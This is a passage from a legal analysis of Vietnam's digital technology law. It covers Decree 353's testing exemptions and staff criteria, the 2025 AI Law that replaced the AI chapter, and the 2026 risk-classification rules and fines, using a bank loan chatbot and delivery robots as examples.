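#### Exemptions and liability

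The firm is exempt only from the legal provisions listed in its permit. It must comply with the rest of the law, including civil law and the rules on personal data and consumer protection. For example, the permit for the delivery robots might lift a ban on unmanned vehicles on pavements but leave in place the rules on storing video of passers-by.

Decree 353 also exempts the firm and the licensing agency from liability, as provided in Article 22 of the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation. Protecting the agency may matter as much as protecting the firm, because officials who expect blame for an accident have little reason to approve a test. The firm must still protect participants under Article 23 of the same law, and it must explain in its safety plan how it will compensate for damage under civil law. If its robot injured a pedestrian, for example, the firm could not claim that it had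 no responsibility for compensation.

### High-quality personnel

Decree 353 also decides who counts as "high-quality" personnel and can receive the benefits in Article 19 of the law. It sets criteria for five groups:

- **People in digital technology companies:** heads of companies with annual revenue of at least VND 26 trillion in one of the last three years, or staff with high incomes. Vietnamese staff must have earned at least five times the country's GDP per person on average over the last two years. Foreigners working in a developed country need three times that country's figure, and other foreigners need five times the figure where they work.
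- **Recent graduates:** people who finished a relevant degree with distinction within the last three years at one of the world's top 500 universities, or with high distinction at one of Vietnam's top 50 institutions.
- **University staff:** deans and institute directors at a top-500 university, or lecturers and scientists there with a doctorate and at least three years' experience.
- **State employees:** heads of division or above who work directly on digital technology, and certain recent recruits.
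- **People with outstanding contributions:** authors of an article in a top-quartile journal within the last five years, or creators of protected intellectual property in a technology or product on an official priority list.

Under the decree, either criterion is enough, so company heads do not also have to meet the income test. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Decree sets criteria for high-quality digital technology workforce* could give the impression that they do.

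A person needs to meet only one criterion, and some are much easier than others. An engineer may need years to reach the income threshold, while a doctoral student can qualify with one journal article. The decree counts only journal articles, which puts AI researchers at a disadvantage because they publish much of their best work at conferences. An AI engineer could also qualify through a patent on a product listed in Circular 31, such as a virtual assistant.

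### The missing AI rules

Decree 353 did not contain the requirements for the two regulated classes. Under Article 1, the decree details Articles 13, 19 and 20 of the DTI Law and provides measures to implement Article 8. None of these is in the AI chapter, and the decree's 36 articles do not mention AI. Decree 354 deals with zones, so it did not contain the requirements either.

MOST's handbook supports the same conclusion about identification signs. It lists no circular on labelling AI products and has no section on the AI chapter, although it appeared in the month the chapter took effect. The handbook explains how companies can reduce their taxes, but a company relying on it could have missed the requirement to tell customers they were dealing with AI.

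The detailed rules that Murata and Nguyen had thought possible by January did not arrive for AI. In practice, this mainly affected high-risk systems. Even if the loan chatbot was high-risk, from 1 January 2026 the software firm only had to follow the principles and give applicants notice. It had no detailed requirements to meet on testing, data quality or human supervision.

The most likely reason is that MOST was already preparing the separate AI Law. On 15 September 2025, five days after the report of the implementation plan, MOST announced that Vietnam would have its first AI law and an updated national AI strategy by the end of the year, according to Tilleke & Gibbins (2025). A draft dated 10 October, VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), already covered the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems. Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which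 the National Assembly passed on 10 December, covers the same five activities.

The Government signed Decree 353 three weeks after that vote, when rules under Article 43 would have applied for only two months. Companies would have had to study them, classify their systems and then start again under the AI Law. If this was why the decree left them out, the omission was a sensible use of officials' time. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, and it fits December better than early September, when the AI Law was still only a plan.

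A short list of products needing an identification sign would have been easier to justify. MOST could have issued it without deciding what made a system high-risk, and companies could have started marking the most obvious cases, such as synthetic video and cloned voices.

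## The repeal of the AI chapter and what remains in 2026

The National Assembly passed the AI Law on 10 December 2025, 86 days after MOST announced it and 22 days before the DTI Law's AI chapter took effect. Deputies discussed and passed it in a single session, the tenth, because MOST had not announced it when the ninth session ended in June.

### The October draft and the case for a new law

The draft of 10 October 2025, in VIBonline's copy, was closer to the EU's AI Act than the AI chapter was. It had four risk levels, the highest being "unacceptable", and defined general-purpose models and the systemic risks they might create. It also proposed a National AI Committee under the Prime Minister and would give people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to a reasonable explanation.

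The Assembly dropped all of this within two months. Quốc hội's text of the enacted law has three risk levels, makes MOST the lead agency, and mentions general-purpose models mainly as something for the State to build and support. People affected by a high-risk system can expect public information about how it works in general, but not an explanation of their own case.

Article 7 of the AI Law prohibits certain acts rather than a class of unacceptable systems. Much of it still depends on purpose, as the DTI Law's ban did, but it is more specific, covering the simulation of real people or events to deceive or manipulate, exploiting the weaknesses of children or disabled people, and disabling human control over a system. Nguyen and Dao thought the DTI Law could not deal with manipulation or social scoring. Article 7 covers some manipulation but does not mention social scoring.

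Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* quotes Minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng as arguing that Vietnam could not let AI "develop freely outside the legal framework". The minister also said the law would open the way for development while managing risks. This is a reason to regulate AI, but not to replace the AI chapter, which was already a legal framework. A better reason is that the chapter left out conformity assessment, incident reporting and compensation. To add them, the Assembly would have had to put most of a second law inside a law about building an industry. The AI Law has 35 articles, compared with the chapter's five.

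The Assembly can be criticized for replacing rules nobody had tried. Companies that had been preparing for the AI chapter since June had to start again, and officials had no experience of it to learn from. But the change would have cost companies more after a few years of compliance work. The Assembly could have spared them the overlap by suspending the chapter before it took effect on 1 January, but it let the chapter run for two months.

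### Article 33 and the 59 days

Article 33 of the AI Law repeals Chapter IV of the DTI Law and the four provisions on AI outside it: the definition in Article 3.9, the promotion policy in Article 4.7, the prohibited uses in Article 12.6 and the database entry in Article 34.2(dd). The repeal took effect with the rest of the AI Law on 1 March 2026, so the AI chapter was in force from 1 January to 28 February. Morrison Foerster's summary of Vietnamese law covers a decree of May 2026, but its description of the DTI Law as having a framework for AI is out of date.

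During those 59 days, the authorities could have enforced only the notice to users, the principles in Article 41 and the ban on harmful uses. The identification sign and the requirements for the two regulated classes never applied because the necessary list and decree were not in place. The first quarterly update to the industry database would have covered a period ending on 31 March, after the repeal.

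No enforcement action under the AI chapter is known. Officials could have asked a company to add a missing notice, but the chapter set no fines. The Government did not issue a decree on fines for the industry until eight months after the repeal. Officials also had little reason to start a case under rules that were about to be repealed.

### Old and new rules

| Subject | AI chapter of the DTI Law | AI Law |
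|---|---|---|
| Classes | High-risk; significant impacts | High, medium and low risk |
| High-risk test | Serious harm, with three exceptions based on design | Considerable harm, with a list from the Prime Minister and exclusions by decree |
| Large multi-purpose systems | A class defined by users, parameters and data | No direct counterpart |
| Who classifies | Not specified | The provider, before use |
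| Notification | None | To MOST, for medium and high risk |
| Conformity assessment | None | Before use, for high risk |
| Notice to users | Provider, unless obvious | Provider, unless another law provides otherwise |
| Marking of output | Sign on product types listed by MOST | Machine-readable mark on AI audio, images and video; visible label on realistic imitations |
| Serious incidents | No reporting duty | Developers and providers must fix and report; deployers and users must record and notify |
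| Compensation | No special rule | Deployer pays for harm from a high-risk system, even if it followed the rules |

A medium-risk system is one that could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they do not realise that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A system that is neither high-risk nor medium-risk is low-risk.

The class of systems with significant impacts disappeared. Article 9 still uses the number of users and the scale of a system's influence to classify systems, but not parameters or training data. The law's first implementing decree also confines classification to AI systems, so a model is covered only as a component of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. This settles whether an inspector should measure a chatbot or the model underneath it, which the AI chapter left open. But it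 also lets a laboratory release a very powerful model without classifying it, as long as someone else builds the product.

Self-classification requires few State resources, but it gives providers an incentive to choose a low class. To limit this, the law requires a provider to keep a file supporting a medium or high classification, and lets it ask MOST for guidance. Officials inspect high-risk systems regularly, and they can order a new classification or suspend a system if the provider misclassified it or lied. But they look at low-risk systems, the class a dishonest provider would prefer, mainly after an incident or complaint.

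Conformity assessment confirms that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Article 14, which include risk management, data quality, technical records, logs and human oversight. An outside body must assess systems on a special certification list. Providers of other high-risk systems can assess them themselves or hire such a body. Providers may not put a high-risk system into use without a satisfactory result, and they must repeat the assessment after a significant change.

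The compensation rule puts the risk on the company closest to the victim. A hospital that runs a high-risk system correctly must still pay a patient the system injures, and can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to reimburse it. A hospital with a weak bargaining position may therefore bear the whole cost of a defect it could not have found. The rule exempts harm caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault, as well as cases of *force majeure* or emergency.

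### Implementing rules

The Government and the Prime Minister have filled in much of the AI Law since March 2026:

- **Decision 367/QD-TTg** sets out the plan for implementing the law. Under it, MOST is to establish a national AI development fund for 2026–2027, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.
- **Decree 142/2026**, issued on 30 April and in force from 1 May, gives the first detailed guidance on the law (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026)). It includes the criteria for high and medium risk.
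- **Decision 33/2026**, issued on 30 June and in force from 15 August, lists the high-risk systems (Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026)).

Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* dates the start of the Government's consultation on Decree 142 to 9 February, when the old AI chapter was still in force. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* explains that Article 15 of the decree requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management system suited to each system's purpose, scale and risk.

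Decision 33 lists 46 systems, according to Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Thirty-one are in transport, and the rest are in education, health, banking, court proceedings, and ethnic and religious affairs (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026)). The education entries include systems that automatically grade and rank students or monitor their behaviour. Employment is not among the six sectors, so the list excludes recruitment tools, which Nguyen and Dao had used as a test case, even when a wrong rejection would do serious harm.

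MOST opened its one-stop AI portal on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). Providers use it to notify MOST of a system's risk level and to report serious incidents. Since 1 March, the AI Law had required providers to give this notice through the portal before putting a system into use. For almost six months, providers of new medium-risk systems therefore could not notify MOST in the way the law prescribed.

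### The loan-screening chatbot under the AI Law

The loan chatbot, which sends recommendations to a bank's loan officer, is now easier to classify. Decision 33 lists banking systems that automatically carry out electronic transactions and those that automatically decide whether to grant credit. The chatbot does neither as long as the officer makes the decision. It seems likely that only listed systems are high-risk, in which case the chatbot is not high-risk.

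The chatbot is probably medium-risk, because an applicant could mistake it for a member of the bank's staff. If so, the software firm must prepare a classification file, notify MOST through the portal and design the chatbot so that applicants can recognise it as AI. If an authority asks, the firm must explain the chatbot's purpose, main input data and safeguards, but not its source code. The bank can rely on the firm's classification. The foreign laboratory that trained the model must help prevent harmful incidents and deal with serious ones, a specific duty it did not have as a developer under the AI chapter.

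If the bank then changes the settings so that the chatbot approves and rejects applications itself, Article 10 requires the bank to work with the software firm to reclassify the chatbot, which becomes high-risk. The firm must complete a conformity assessment, and the bank must be able to intervene in the chatbot's decisions. If the chatbot harms an applicant even though both have met these requirements, the bank must pay compensation.

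Two versions in between are harder:

- The chatbot rejects weak applications automatically but leaves every approval to an officer. A refusal is a decision about granting credit, so this version probably belongs on the list.
- The officer approves every recommendation without reading it. On paper a human still decides, although the result for applicants is the same as under full automation.

The EU avoids the second problem because its credit-scoring rule also covers scores that only support a decision. Vietnam may deal with it through banking rules. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking* (2026) describes a draft circular, expected in 2026, that would apply to credit institutions, foreign bank branches and credit information companies, among others.

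### Grace periods for existing systems

Providers and deployers of systems already in operation before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if the system is in health, education or finance. The systems may keep running until then, unless the authorities find a risk of serious harm and order a suspension or shutdown.

The repeal and the grace periods together created a gap. Suppose the bank launched its chatbot in January 2026. Until 1 March, the software firm had to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI. That duty then ended, and the firm does not have to meet the new one until September 2027. Unless another law required the notice, the firm could have removed it for those 18 months. The Assembly could have prevented this by keeping Article 44.1 of the DTI Law in force for existing systems. A careful company would keep the notice anyway, since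 it would have to restore it later.

A competitor that launches the same chatbot in December 2026 has no grace period. For now, the AI Law therefore burdens new systems more than older ones, even when an older one has many more users.

### What the DTI Law still does for AI

The DTI Law still provides AI companies with tax and investment incentives, benefits for qualified staff and permission to test products that other laws would block. Article 20 of the AI Law entitles organisations working in AI to the highest incentives under several bodies of law, including the law on the digital technology industry. The repeal of the promotion policy in Article 4.7 therefore changed little for investors. Article 33 also did not change the DTI Law's incentive articles or their implementing rules in Decree 353, which LuatVietnam's *4 policies on support and incentives for the digital technology industry*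 summarises.

Besides these incentives and those in the new Law on High Technology, Vietnam has cut corporate income tax by 30 percent in 2026 and 2027 for eligible companies with revenue of up to VND 10 billion, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). The cut could help a small AI start-up but not a large data centre. In November 2026 the Government set fines for companies that fraudulently obtain the special treatment for large AI data centres, so that treatment was still part of its rules then.

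The repeal of Article 3.9 removed the DTI Law's definition of an AI system. Officials deciding whether a project develops one will most likely turn to the definition in Article 3.2 of the AI Law, although it formally applies only within that law. This definition resembles the old one and leaves the same doubt about whether models with fixed parameters count as AI systems. A tax office could in theory refuse incentives for such models, but this is unlikely.

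Article 3.9 had also expressly classified AI systems as digital technology products. They should still qualify as software, and MOST's list of key products in Circular 31 includes several kinds of AI. This problem affects the personnel rules less because most of their criteria concern income, degrees and publications.

The AI Law has made controlled testing more useful for AI. Article 21 places AI tests under the law on science, technology and innovation, one of the two laws on which Decree 353 is based. The authorities may also accept test results as evidence of conformity, or use them to reduce a company's duties under the AI Law. The Da Nang firm with the driverless delivery robots could benefit, since Decision 33 includes advanced self-driving control in its transport section.

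It is less clear where the firm should apply. Under Decree 353, it applies to Da Nang's People's Committee, but MOST's portal now accepts applications to test AI. The AI Law assigns the decision to the "competent" authority without specifying which one, so the firm may have to file through the portal and still wait for the city to decide.

### Fines under Decree 401

The Government issued Decree 401/2026, on fines in the digital technology industry, on 4 November 2026, according to Báo Thanh tra's *Thẩm quyền xử phạt của thanh tra* (2026). The maximum is VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million (a little under US$8,000) for organisations, as Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) gives the main bands:

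| Violation | Fine (VND million) |
|---|---|
| Failing to provide, update or share data for the industry database | 10–60 |
| Obstructing lawful industry activities or supporting illegal ones | 90–140 |
| Using digital technology products or services for prohibited acts, unless another specialised law applies | 140–170 |
| Exploiting industry activities to harm national interests, security, human rights, health or life | 170–200 |
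| Fraud to obtain support for innovative start-up projects | 90–140 |
| Fraud to obtain incentives for major production projects or large AI data centres | 150–200 |

Le Courrier gives 22 November as the start date, but Vietnam Briefing and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) give 22 December. The later date is more likely, since on 2 December Báo Văn Hóa was still describing the decree as upcoming.

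In these summaries, the decree mentions AI directly only in the band of fines for data centres. The AI data centre in the earlier tax example would save VND 235 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum fine in that band, so losing the incentive would hurt the company far more than the fine. Fraud on that scale could be prosecuted as a crime instead of fined, which the decree leaves to criminal law.

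Other fine bands could apply to AI indirectly. Someone who sells software designed to help criminals might be fined for supporting prohibited acts, whether or not the software uses AI. But Decree 401 cannot restore the DTI Law's repealed AI duties, and the official summary lists no fines for breaking the AI Law's rules on notices, classification or incidents. The decree therefore provides no fine for a software firm whose new loan chatbot fails to identify itself as AI. Article 29 of the AI Law leaves AI fines to the Government, which would need to set them in another decree. Companies testing AI products are also subject to Decree 415/2026 on fines in science and technology, which covers breaches of the controlled testing rules (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026)). The Da Nang firm could therefore be fined for breaking the terms of its test.
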